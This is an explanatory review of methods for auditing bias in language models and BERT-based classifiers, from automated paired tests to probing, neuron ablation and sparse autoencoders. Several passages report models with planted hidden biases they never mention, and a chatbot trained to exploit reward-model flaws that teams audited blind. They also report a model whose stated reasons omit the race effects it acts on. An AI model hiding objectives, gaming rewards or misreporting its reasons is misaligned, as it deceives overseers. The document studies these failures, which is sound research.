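Arcuschin and colleagues ran the models at a setting that lets answers vary, so a model might reject an application that it would approve on a second reading. The 75 flips in the "wrong" direction are therefore not surprising, and even a striking pair proves little by itself. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor with an income of $156,564. The model rejected the application as possibly fraudulent when he was described as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when he was described as African American. The stronger evidence comes from all 1,490 pairs, where flips in this direction outnumbered flips in the other by 6% of the total.

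The paper's reported confidence intervals are too wide, so they are not a good reason to doubt its tests. Only 67% of the 52 effects it reports have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but the paper calculates these intervals with a method meant for two separate groups of applicants, which ignores the pairing. In the invented example, if the model approves about half the applications, this method gives an interval of 0.2 to 5.8 points, while one that uses the pairing gives 1.8 to 4.2.

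The software checks the results after each round so that it can stop testing a concept early, which cut the cost of the study from about $7,500 to $5,000. Repeated checks make a low p-value more likely to arise by chance, so the software uses the O'Brien–Fleming rule from clinical trials, which requires much stronger evidence early on. With 60 concepts, a result halfway through would need a p-value below about 0.000002. If the flips in the example came at a steady rate, the concept would pass after about two thirds of the pairs. The software also stops testing a concept when its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%.

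### What the models reacted to

For each bias, the table lists how many of the seven models showed it without stating it as a reason, and the size of the effect in percentage points.

| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
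| Minority religions | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| Writers of correct English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
| Writers with a formal tone | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

The software rediscovered the gender and race biases that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same résumés. The last three rows are the new findings. The total of 52 effects overstates the number of distinct biases because it counts the same bias several times. For instance, six of the hiring concepts were versions of gender, some changing the name and others the pronouns.

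A concept marked with a dash may still have affected the models' decisions. In a follow-up test on hiring, correct English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the software filtered it out because 79% of the model's answers mentioned it. The software also dropped a 20-point advantage for living near the job. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry under admissions mainly because its answers mention applicants' backgrounds so often that the software discarded 69 of 79 concepts before testing them. The filter is useful for checking whether a model's stated reasons are complete, but it makes the results a poor guide to which applicants lose most.

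Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial effect favoured the minority group. Researchers found the opposite gender bias in BERT, which associated most jobs with men. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected the models, but they had no direct evidence for this.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The coefficient for being female rose from 0.02 to 0.14, and the one for being Black from 0.02 to 0.09. However, the coefficient for education rose similarly, from 0.02 to 0.13, so the trained models may react more strongly to everything in an application. The penalty for disability also doubled, which overcorrection would not explain.

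Gao and colleagues found that racial bias in hiring reversed direction between generations of chat models, so we shouldn't expect an encoder from 2018 to have the same biases as a chat model from 2025.

The Spanish result is the least certain of the new findings. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a job that didn't require Spanish. To test whether any second language would help, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models, while French and German had effects between −2.5 and 2. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models associate Spanish with an ethnic background. But none of these effects passed the full procedure, and QwQ was not among the four models.

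The Spanish effect may also arise because adding almost any skill to a résumé seems to help a little. To check how much the wording of the edits matters, they rewrote the résumé pairs for nine concepts three times and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. All nine effects were positive every time. Spanish averaged 1.6 points, less than knowing Microsoft Office (1.8) or how to operate equipment (2.3). A paired test can't separate this general benefit from a preference for Spanish unless the other résumé in each pair gains a comparable skill.

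### How much the search misses

Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their software on planted biases, as Kruspe had suggested. They secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B always to approve or reject loans because of one concept and never to mention it. They planted 20 concepts, each in both directions, and the software detected 34 of the 40 biases (85%) and identified the direction correctly each time. All six misses occurred because the filter misclassified the concept as one the model had cited.

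Natural biases are probably harder to catch, because a model that "always" rejects one group has a far larger bias than 3 points. The 20 concepts also came from the software's earlier proposals, so the experiment shows how well the testing works but not whether o3 would have proposed the bias.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that some planted biases are much harder to find than others. Language-model agents investigated models with a planted bias about race, gender or age, and did best on race and worst on age. Models with the race bias used race in their reasoning 79% of the time when they gave the biased answer, compared with 9% for age. Biases may be easier to find when they appear in a model's reasoning, but three biases are too few to establish a rule. A classifier built on BERT produces no reasoning for an investigator to read.

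Repeated runs also gave different results. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the software found a gender bias every time, biases about English and tone four times, and a bias about ethnicity only twice. When runs found the same bias, they agreed on its direction. A positive finding is therefore fairly trustworthy, but a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

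The main limit, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the software never tests a bias that o3 does not propose. Its rediscovery of gender and race biases is weak evidence of how serious this limit is, because o3 was prompted to pay special attention to protected attributes. Using only 30 examples is a further restriction, since a feature that occurs in 2% of inputs has only a 45% chance of appearing among 30 chosen at random. Sorting the inputs into groups first improves those odds only if the feature affects the grouping.

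An auditor can add proposals from experts or other models. Expanding the list from 60 concepts to 600 raises the evidence required for each one only from about 3.3 standard deviations to 3.9. The obstacle is the amount of testing, since each new concept can require thousands more decisions from the audited model.

Two other projects show the proposing model how the audited model behaves. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined a reward model, which scores answers during chatbot training. It generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of answers, checked the explanations by altering the answers, and arrived at six preferences. *BiasScope* (2026) starts with a short list of known biases and adds to it as a "teacher" model studies the mistakes of a model that judges answers. Behaviour can reveal a preference that nobody would guess from the inputs, but not a reaction to something absent from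 the examples, so these methods can still miss rare triggers.

Better proposals may not be enough. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tested an agent that looks for hidden relationships in synthetic datasets. In most of its misses, the agent had already found the relevant variable. This is an encouraging sign that an agent can propose the right variable, but these datasets had named variables, which a collection of headlines lacks.

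An agent that chooses its own tests can also err by favoring tests that would confirm its guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven language models guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples. The models often proposed examples that fitted their guess instead of ones that could refute it. Instructions to counter this raised their success rate from 42% to 56%. The problem matters less in the work of Arcuschin and colleagues, where o3 does not determine which results count.

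### Searching for situations or categories

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, turned the problem around. They fixed the attributes (sex, race and religion) and searched for situations in which a chatbot treats the groups differently. One model writes a question with a slot for the group, such as "I am a {male/female} co-founder", and the chatbot answers three times for each group. A judge model then scores the answers, and these scores determine the question's fitness:

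fitness = bias × N(relevance) × N(acknowledgement) × (1 − refusal / 2), where N(x) = (6 − x) / 5

Bias and relevance are each scored from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning no bias. Relevance is high when the group ought to affect the answer, as in some medical questions. Acknowledgement is high when the chatbot openly discusses the bias, and refusal is 1 when it declines to answer for one of the groups. Suppose a question scores 4 for bias, 2 for relevance and 1 for acknowledgement, with no refusal. Its fitness is 4 × 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. If the chatbot had discussed the bias openly and scored 4 for acknowledgement, the fitness would be 1.28, below the 1.8 threshold for keeping a question.

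The software keeps the fittest questions, rewrites or replaces others, and writes more on topics that have worked while still trying new topics. Staab and colleagues ran it on six models, removed poor questions by hand, and put the remaining 407 to nine other models. When asked to draft a proposal for dividing a start-up's shares, Grok-4 gave a male founder 40% but a female founder an equal third. Average bias was low, ranging from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B on the questions about sex. Replacing explicit mentions of the group with first names reduced fitness by about 40%.

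More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. If the models erred independently, each would need to give a biased answer only about 11% of the time to produce that figure. The software also chose the questions to provoke bias, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet it. The method is good at finding where a listed bias appears, but it would never discover an unlisted one, such as a bias about formal English.

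Rani, Singh and colleagues (*Open-DeBias*, 2025) tested encoders for bias without fixing the categories in advance. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 150,000 captions of everyday photographs and asked it what biases each might involve. After cleaning, this produced 31 categories, including weather, cleanliness and meal times, and 473,602 multiple-choice questions. A model should answer "unknown" when the caption doesn't contain the answer.

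Many of these questions test caution more than bias. For "Woman under a pink umbrella in the city", the correct answer about the weather is "unknown", though "rainy" is a sensible guess. Some answers also contain stereotypes. For example, the dataset treats a bathroom with expensive finishes as evidence that its owners are upper middle class.

Rani and colleagues mainly aimed to remove biases. They added small trainable parts to RoBERTa and trained them on five of the categories. Race was not one of the five, but RoBERTa's score on questions about race still rose from 0.31 to 0.94. This is useful if it carries over to real tools, but the training may mostly have taught RoBERTa when to answer "unknown". The low score before training shows that the model guessed, but doesn't show whether its guesses favoured anyone.

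### Running the test on a classifier built on BERT

Bohannon's sentiment tool classified nearly any text about Trump as negative. To test for this bias, an auditor would collect headlines that make sense with any politician's name, such as "____ praised for response to storm", and run each with "Trump" and with another name. The auditor can then apply McNemar's test using only the two labels for each headline. It is best to repeat the comparison with several other names, since a difference between two politicians could come from how the tool treats either one.

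Bohannon described a bias so large that very few headlines would be enough to detect it. Suppose the tool labels all 20 flattering headlines positive when they contain another name and negative when they contain "Trump". Without a bias, the chance of a result this one-sided is about one in 500,000. That passes the threshold for 60 concepts using 20 pairs instead of 2,500.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell ran a similar test in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), published the same year the "Trump" problem became public. They took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the gap between the highest and lowest score for the same comment averaged 0.36 to 0.42. "I hate Katy Perry" scored −0.10 and "I hate Rihanna" scored −0.60.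 They warn that some names should change the score, since "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" express opposite opinions. Changing the name in a headline can also change the facts, so the check for confounded pairs is still necessary.

An auditor who can see the tool's probabilities should compare them too. If changing a name raises the probability of "negative" from 0.55 to 0.95, the label stays the same, so McNemar's test misses the shift. A paired t-test on the probabilities would include it.

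The procedure is simpler for a BERT classifier. Its output includes no reasons, so both filters on stated reasons are unnecessary. It normally gives the same answer to the same text every time, so random variation no longer causes flips. Early stopping also matters less, because running the audited models took about 70% of Arcuschin and colleagues' budget, and BERT is far cheaper to run.

The filters also remove many legitimate criteria. They discarded 59 of 90 concepts for GPT-4.1 in hiring, and models often cite good reasons such as experience. Without them, an audit of a sentiment tool would list "profit" and "lawsuit" alongside "Trump" as words that change the verdict, and a person would have to decide which of these effects are faults.

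*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that this kind of search works on BERT. The classifiers it tests decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads training examples and proposes patterns as short computer rules, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The software keeps rules that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits the pattern out of some examples without changing the relation between the sentences, and a paired t-test checks whether the classifier's probability for that label falls. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six.

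They found no such pattern in the sentiment classifiers they tested. Those classifiers were trained on film reviews, so the result is weak evidence about a tool for political headlines.

Their method would find the "Trump" bias only if it came from the labelled headlines. If it came from BERT's pre-training, the name might not correlate with the labels, and the software would discard it before testing the classifier. Pre-training is a plausible source. *You are grounded!* (2020) had language models continue sentences about people with various first names, and "Donald" was among the three names with the most negative continuations in three versions of GPT-2. "Bernie" and "Hillary" also ranked high, which suggests that an auditor should test politicians' names in general. To cover both sources, the auditor should test every proposed concept on the classifier, whether or not it correlates with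 a label.

A current language model that reads political headlines would probably propose politicians' names, but the auditor doesn't have to depend on this if the classifier takes little compute to run. Testing the 1,000 most common names in 20 headlines each takes about 40,000 classifications if each name-headline pair has its own comparison. The significance threshold, corrected for 1,000 tests, would be 0.00005, and a name that flips all 20 labels in the same direction would still pass. This search would find "Trump" without anyone suspecting it, along with any other common name that has as strong an effect. It works because names are easy to list and swap. Someone or something still has to propose biases about tone, or biases that appear only when two features occur together.

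## Tracing a bias inside the network

Swapping names in headlines can show that "Trump" changes a sentiment tool's rating to negative, but not what happens inside the network. Anyone with a copy of the model can investigate that by reading information out of its vectors or by changing one of its parts and running it again.

Researchers use probing to read information out of a network. They collect the network's vectors for many texts and train a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict something about each text, such as the gender of the person it describes. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the network may not use it. For example, the vectors for film reviews probably reveal how long each review is, but a sentiment tool may ignore length.

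In an intervention, the researcher changes one component of the network, leaves everything else alone and runs the same text again. If the output changes, the component has a causal effect on it. Unlike a doctor, who can never observe the same patient both with and without a drug, the researcher can run the same sentence through the same network under any number of conditions.

### What a probe can read in BERT

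In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed BERT, RoBERTa and other encoders one layer at a time. They used 396,347 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations.

A probe's accuracy can mislead, because a probe can often learn to classify even the vectors of an untrained network. The researchers therefore measured how many bits it would take to send the gender labels to someone who already had the vectors. Without the vectors, each label takes one bit. With them, the sender transmits a first batch at one bit per label, and both sides train a probe on it. The better the probe predicts the next batch, the fewer bits that batch takes. Both sides then retrain the probe on the larger set of labels and repeat the process. The compression is the number of bits needed without the vectors divided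 by the number needed with them, so a high value means that gender is easy to read from the vectors.

The final layer of the smaller BERT had a compression of 23.5, or about 0.04 bits per biography. A probe that typically gave the correct gender a probability of 97% would achieve this. In the encoders tested, gender became harder to read in the middle of the network, eventually harder than in an untrained copy with random weights. It then became much easier to read, and was easiest in the last layer.

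Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is much easier to read there than in the untrained copy of the model. This definition is very broad, because a biography normally contains "he" or "she" and a model has to keep track of which in order to process the text. The result shows that any classifier built on BERT can use gender information, but it doesn't show that BERT encodes a stereotype.

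They also probed models that researchers had altered to reduce bias. The most effective method was to train the larger BERT from the start on text with the gendered words replaced, which cut the compression in its final layer from 23.1 to 12.0. Gender was still easy to read at 12.0, which means only 0.08 bits per biography, or a typical probability of 94% for the correct gender. Another method, which randomly switches off more of the network during extra training, moved the smaller BERT's CrowS-Pairs score slightly closer to neutral (from 58.0 to 57.3) but made gender easier to read (compression rose from 23.5 to 24.6). A model's output can therefore become a little fairer while the gender information remains inside it.

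Fine-tuning had a bigger effect. After Zakizadeh and Pilehvar trained the encoders to predict occupations, gender was much harder to detect, often harder than in the untrained copies. They suggest that much of the bias in finished classifiers may come from the new classification layer. This fits Steed and colleagues' finding that the fine-tuning data matter more than BERT's original bias. Probing cannot confirm the explanation, though, because some information about gender remained, and only an intervention could show whether the classifier used it.

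### Dividing an effect into its parts

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from medical statistics to language models. Suppose a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug then affects the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, changing a word in the input corresponds to giving the drug, and a component of the network is the mediator.

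They mainly studied GPT-2, which predicts the next word. For a sentence such as "The nurse said that", they measured

y = P(he) / P(she)

or, for a stereotypically male job, the reverse. A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. They then replaced "nurse" with "man" and defined three effects:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with the mediator held at its "nurse" value) / y(nurse) − 1

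indirect effect = y(nurse, with the mediator set to its "man" value) / y(nurse) − 1

The ratios in the first two rows below are theirs, and those in the last two are invented:

| Word in the sentence | State of the mediator | P(he) / P(she) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | as for "nurse" | 0.14 | – |
| man | as for "man" | 13.1 | total: 92.6 |
| man | as for "nurse" | 12.6 | direct: 89 |
| nurse | as for "man" | 0.70 | indirect: 4 |

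In the last row, the model's input is still "nurse", but one component behaves as if the word were "man". This raises the probability of "he" relative to "she" fivefold, so the component carries some of the information that decides the pronoun, though most of the effect passes through other parts of the network.

The total effect measures more than stereotyping. If the model had no gender preference for nurses, with a ratio of 1, the total effect would still be 12.1, because "man" rightly makes "he" more likely. Over 17 sentence patterns and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 for the small GPT-2 and 225 for the largest, compared with 0.12 for a network with random weights. The effects correlated moderately (0.35 to 0.45) with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is, so they partly reflect stereotypes.

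Vig and colleagues tested two kinds of mediator. The first was the neuron, meaning a single number in the vector for the profession at some layer. In the small GPT-2, setting 4% of the neurons to their "man" values had as much effect as setting all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the initial word vectors or the first layer. This is not very surprising, because replacing the initial vector for "nurse" with the one for "man" amounts to changing the word.

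Changing the neurons one at a time produced effects that added up to only 4.0, compared with 112 for changing them all together. The researchers conclude that neurons reinforce one another. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, though, because the effects are ratios and ratios compound. If each of a thousand neurons raised the ratio by 0.4%, their separate effects would add up to 4, but together they would multiply the ratio by 54. Either way, testing neurons one at a time would badly underestimate their combined effect.

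The second kind of mediator was the attention head, a component that controls how much each word draws on the other words. Vig and colleagues used sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she ____". The ending "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and tracked the effect through each head. Ten of the small GPT-2's 144 heads had as much effect as all 144 together, and the first six the researchers selected were in the fourth and fifth of its 12 layers. One of the most important heads linked the pronoun directly to the person the stereotype suggests.

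Many of the other 134 heads counteracted the bias, which is partly why only ten heads could match the total effect. The researchers also left out sentences in which the model went against the stereotype, along with the weakest quarter of the rest. With all 160 sentences included, the total effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12. The ten heads are best understood as transmitting the stereotype in cases where the model applies it.

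In the larger BERT, the effect on the same kind of sentence was concentrated in a few heads when the endings were scored one way but not another. Masked models have no single natural way to score an ending of several words, just as they have none for whole sentences. The finding that a few heads carry gender bias is therefore well supported for GPT-2 but unproven for BERT.

### Heads that only look responsible

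Many later methods rank attention heads by some statistic and then switch off the top ones. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested one such method on two chat models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Alam asked the models which of two social groups was, for example, more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group and fair if it declined to choose, and heads that contributed more to unfair answers scored higher.

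In Qwen, these scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on whether an answer was long or short. The obvious explanation was that the "bias heads" were tracking length, since naming a group takes fewer words than declining to name one. Four more correlation-based checks supported this explanation.

Alam then tested this explanation by changing the length directly, asking the same 60 questions with instructions either to answer in one short sentence or to explain in detail. Among the short answers, length accounted for just 1% of the variation in the heads' scores, so the explanation was wrong. The wording of the prompt accounted for 64% of the variation across all the answers. The test also could not show whether the heads responded to unfairness or just to the mention of a group, because the two nearly always occurred together in the short answers.

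Switching off the selected heads did not make either model fairer. The experiment was able to detect an effect, since switching off heads selected in the same way for *fair* answers largely removed the models' ability to decline. In one test on Llama, unfairness appeared to fall by about 13 percentage points, but 31% of the answers had become impossible to classify, so the drop may reflect damage to the model rather than fairer answers.

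### Social bias neurons

In *The Devil is in the Neurons* (2024), Liu, Liu and colleagues looked for the source of bias inside BERT and RoBERTa. The neurons they studied, which differ from Vig and colleagues', are units in the feed-forward part of each layer. This part processes each word's vector separately, after the attention heads have combined information from different words. The smaller BERT has about 37,000 of these neurons.

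The search works as follows:

1. Write a sentence such as "The gender of this lonely person is ____", and choose a pair of groups, here female and male.
2. Measure the gap, which is the difference between the probabilities of the two groups, ignoring its sign.
3. Raise one neuron from 0 to its normal value in 20 small steps, and at each step calculate how sensitive the gap is to that neuron.
4. Average the sensitivities and multiply by the neuron's normal value. This is its score.
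5. Select every neuron that scores at least a fifth as much as the highest-scoring one, and set them all to 0.

In symbols, if w is the neuron's normal value and G(v) is the gap when the neuron has the value v,

score = w × ∫₀¹ G′(αw) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this score equals G(w) − G(0), which is how much the gap would shrink if the neuron were off. If the gap is normally 0.30 and falls to 0.24 without the neuron, the score is 0.06. So this method, unlike a probe, estimates the result of an intervention.

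Liu and colleagues applied the method to 19 pairs of groups, with 17 templates and 600 adjectives. To check the neurons it identified, they switched those neurons off in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to be less biased. For gender and negative adjectives, this shrank the gap by 23%, while doubling the neurons' values widened it by 29%. Changing random neurons made almost no difference. This is a weak check, because the method selects neurons for having this effect. A better test is whether switching them off also reduces bias on StereoSet, whose sentences Liu and colleagues did not write. They used only the half of StereoSet in which a word fills a blank.

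| Model | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modelling score (ideal 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.93 | 87.29 |
| BERT, bias neurons off | 52.78 | 86.64 |
| BERT, all neurons tied to either group off | 51.01 | 31.47 |
| RoBERTa | 62.46 | 91.70 |
| RoBERTa, bias neurons off | 57.43 | 91.39 |

The preference for stereotypes fell by 60% in BERT and 40% in RoBERTa, and the models remained almost as good at telling sensible words from nonsense. The choice of neurons matters, because switching off every neuron connected with either group (third row) gave an even better stereotype score but made BERT prefer the nonsense word in more than two thirds of cases.

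These are good results for a method that takes so little compute. But Liu and colleagues didn't test accuracy on any downstream task, so we don't know whether a sentiment tool or a résumé screener built on the altered BERT would work as well, or treat people more equally.

The method found very few neurons, an average of about one for gender and 15 for ethnicity, mostly in the last three layers. For a given pair of groups and type of adjective, different templates led to mostly the same neurons, which suggests that the method isn't just picking up the wording. Different pairs of groups or types of adjective shared almost no neurons. BERT therefore has no general prejudice neuron that an auditor could find by studying gender and then use to discover other biases.

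The number of neurons found is a poor measure of a model's bias, because the threshold depends on the highest score. In any model with a positive score, at least one neuron will pass, however small the bias. Liu and colleagues found about ten neurons on average in both RoBERTa and FairBERTa, though more of FairBERTa's were in the early layers. They infer that retraining moved the bias neurons instead of removing them. But the counts could also be equal if each of FairBERTa's neurons had much less effect.

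In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) applied the same scoring method to three chat models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They used CrowS-Pairs sentences to find the neurons and measured the effect on a separate test. In that test, a model must answer questions about people but isn't given enough information, so it should say that the answer is unknown.

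| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% → 43.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% → 52.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% → 39.5% |

Llama's bias fell the most, but it also lost the most knowledge. Part of the drop in its bias score may therefore come from damage to the model, since a model that picks between the two people at random also scores zero.

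Gamboa and colleagues also tried selecting neurons that are active mainly when the model reads biased sentences. Switching those off reduced bias by only 1 to 20%, compared with 22 to 85% for the neurons chosen by their effect on the output. A neuron that responds to biased text therefore does not necessarily contribute to biased output. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons that respond to cues about race and ethnicity. Biased behaviour persisted even after the researchers reversed the signs of the most active ones.

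### Editing the direction for race

A concept may also correspond to a direction in the model's vector space rather than to particular neurons. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used such directions to remove bias from models that screen job applicants.

Karvonen and Marks first showed that the usual tests miss the bias. They gave chat models real résumés with names typical of Black or White people and of men or women, and instructed the models not to discriminate. In this simple setting, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates rose from 2% to 11%. Claude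 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9%.

Across all their tests, the gaps reached 12% and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they probably don't explain the result. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and it never mentioned race or gender as a reason.

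To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal vectors of four models with public weights, in these steps:

1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in race, and average its vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and rescale the result. This gives a direction for race, u, of length 1.
3. Find where each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
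4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every vector v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

They did the same for gender, in every layer. Suppose the averages lie at 1 and 3 along the direction for race, so b is 2. A vector at 2.8 then moves down by 0.8 and one at 1.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end up at 2. Their components at right angles to that direction don't change.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by less than half a point in two models, by 1.1 points in the third and by 3.7 in the fourth. Deleting the direction, instead of moving vectors to the midpoint, had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

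In the most informative experiment, Karvonen and Marks used résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured the résumés that listed Howard or Morehouse. From a paired test alone, an auditor couldn't tell whether the models were reacting to race or to something else about the colleges. But the edit removed most of the gap, even though it used a direction learned from artificial examples that had nothing to do with colleges. This is fairly strong evidence that the models were inferring race.

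### Features that nobody named

All of these methods require the auditor to choose a bias to look for. A probe needs gender labels, mediation analysis needs "he" and "she", Liu and colleagues' scores need a pair of groups, and Karvonen and Marks's method needs examples sorted by race. The methods can explain a listed bias, and sometimes reveal that an unfamiliar cue, such as a college, is a sign of a familiar one. They can't find a bias nobody has listed, such as one against a particular politician.

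A sparse autoencoder might. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few features from a very long list. Each of the 768 numbers in one of BERT's vectors usually reflects many unrelated things at once. A sparse autoencoder could describe each vector with, say, 10,000 features, of which only 30 may be active at a time. One common version computes

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂))

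x̂ = W₂z + b₃

Here x is the model's vector and z is the list of features. TopK keeps only the largest values (30 in this example), and ReLU turns any negative ones into zeros. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to bring the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Nobody chooses the features in advance. Because any one text involves only a few ideas, the features often correspond to recognisable ideas, such as Arabic text or the Byzantine Empire. A language model then names each feature by comparing texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak.

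Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are the right tool for finding concepts nobody has specified. They were responding to discouraging results. In 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did no better than classifiers built on the original vectors, and prompting a model steered its behaviour better than adjusting a feature did. Peng and colleagues point out that all these tasks start from a known concept, such as whether a person is a basketball player, and that sparse autoencoders have done better when the task is to discover which concepts matter.

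Peng and colleagues' main example is a study of what makes readers click on headlines. It trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing the headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods, including asking a language model directly. Another study applied the same method to people's ratings of chatbot answers, which companies use in training. It found that raters often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Nobody had listed these biases beforehand, but they were in the raters' judgements, not in a network. Peng and colleagues also propose using the method to audit hiring tools, but they report no results for this.

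An auditor could try the same steps on Bohannon's sentiment tool, looking for features that predict the verdict "negative". A feature for mentions of Trump might well be among them, and the auditor wouldn't have to suspect a bias about politicians beforehand. Unlike Arcuschin and colleagues' software, which produces candidate biases from 30 examples, this search would use every text the auditor has. But the feature would only correlate with the verdict. If most headlines about Trump really are negative, it would predict the verdict of a perfectly accurate tool too. The auditor would still have to swap names in the headlines to see whether the verdict changes.

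A later test will expose a false lead, so Peng and colleagues say that unreliable features matter less in this kind of search. But if the autoencoder never learns a feature for some dialect or surname, no later test will reveal that it is missing.

So far, most work of this kind on bias starts from a list of biases to look for. Several projects in 2026 studied the reward models used in chatbot training. *SteerRM* finds and suppresses features linked to formatting, using pairs of answers that differ only in format or style. *BiasReducer* trains some of its features to represent attributes chosen beforehand, such as length and confidence, because a sparse autoencoder alone doesn't determine which feature represents which attribute. *RewardExplainer* doesn't need predefined attributes, but it uses the model's scores rather than its internal features.

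### Blind audits

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known test of whether people can find a hidden bias. They invented a set of biases that reward models supposedly have, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a chatbot to exploit them. Four teams then investigated the chatbot without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered that it was aiming for high scores from flawed reward models. The fourth team, which could only talk to the chatbot, did not discover this.

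The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, conversations designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data. The result shows that access matters, although only one team went without it, and its failure could partly be bad luck. The result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the same teams also had the training data. That data included documents that plainly described the invented biases, so a team could find them by reading. BERT was trained on novels and Wikipedia, without any documents written to explain its biases.

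*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger comparison, using 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that use only the model's inputs and outputs, especially those that use other language models to write varied prompts. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, which supports the worry about the earlier audit.

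This is evidence against relying on internal tools to find unlisted biases in chatbots, but it is weaker evidence against using them on encoders. A chatbot's bias can show up in any of the thousands of sentences it writes, while a classifier built on BERT returns only a label and a probability for each text, so an auditor can learn less from its output. The auditor has to decide what to vary in the input, and features from inside the network could suggest where to start.

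## How far the comparison with biology holds

Bohannon remarked that computer scientists will need the skills of a biologist, without specifying which ones. Biologists observe how animals behave, take specimens apart, disable genes to see what changes, and follow embryos as they grow. They also estimate how many species they have not yet found. Researchers have tried most of these methods on language models, with mixed results.

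### Observing behaviour

About half a year before Metz's article, *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, April 2019) proposed a science of observing AI systems much as zoologists observe animals. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), Iyad Rahwan recruited 22 co-authors from fields including economics, anthropology and evolutionary biology.

Their framework comes from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who shared a 1973 Nobel Prize for founding the study of animal behaviour. He explained a behaviour by answering four questions about it. The last column of the table below applies these questions to the fault in Bohannon's sentiment tool.

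| Question | A bird's song | The "Trump" fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the body produces it? | Which parts of the network turn the name into a negative verdict? |
| Development | How does a young bird acquire it? | Did it come from pre-training or from the labelled headlines? |
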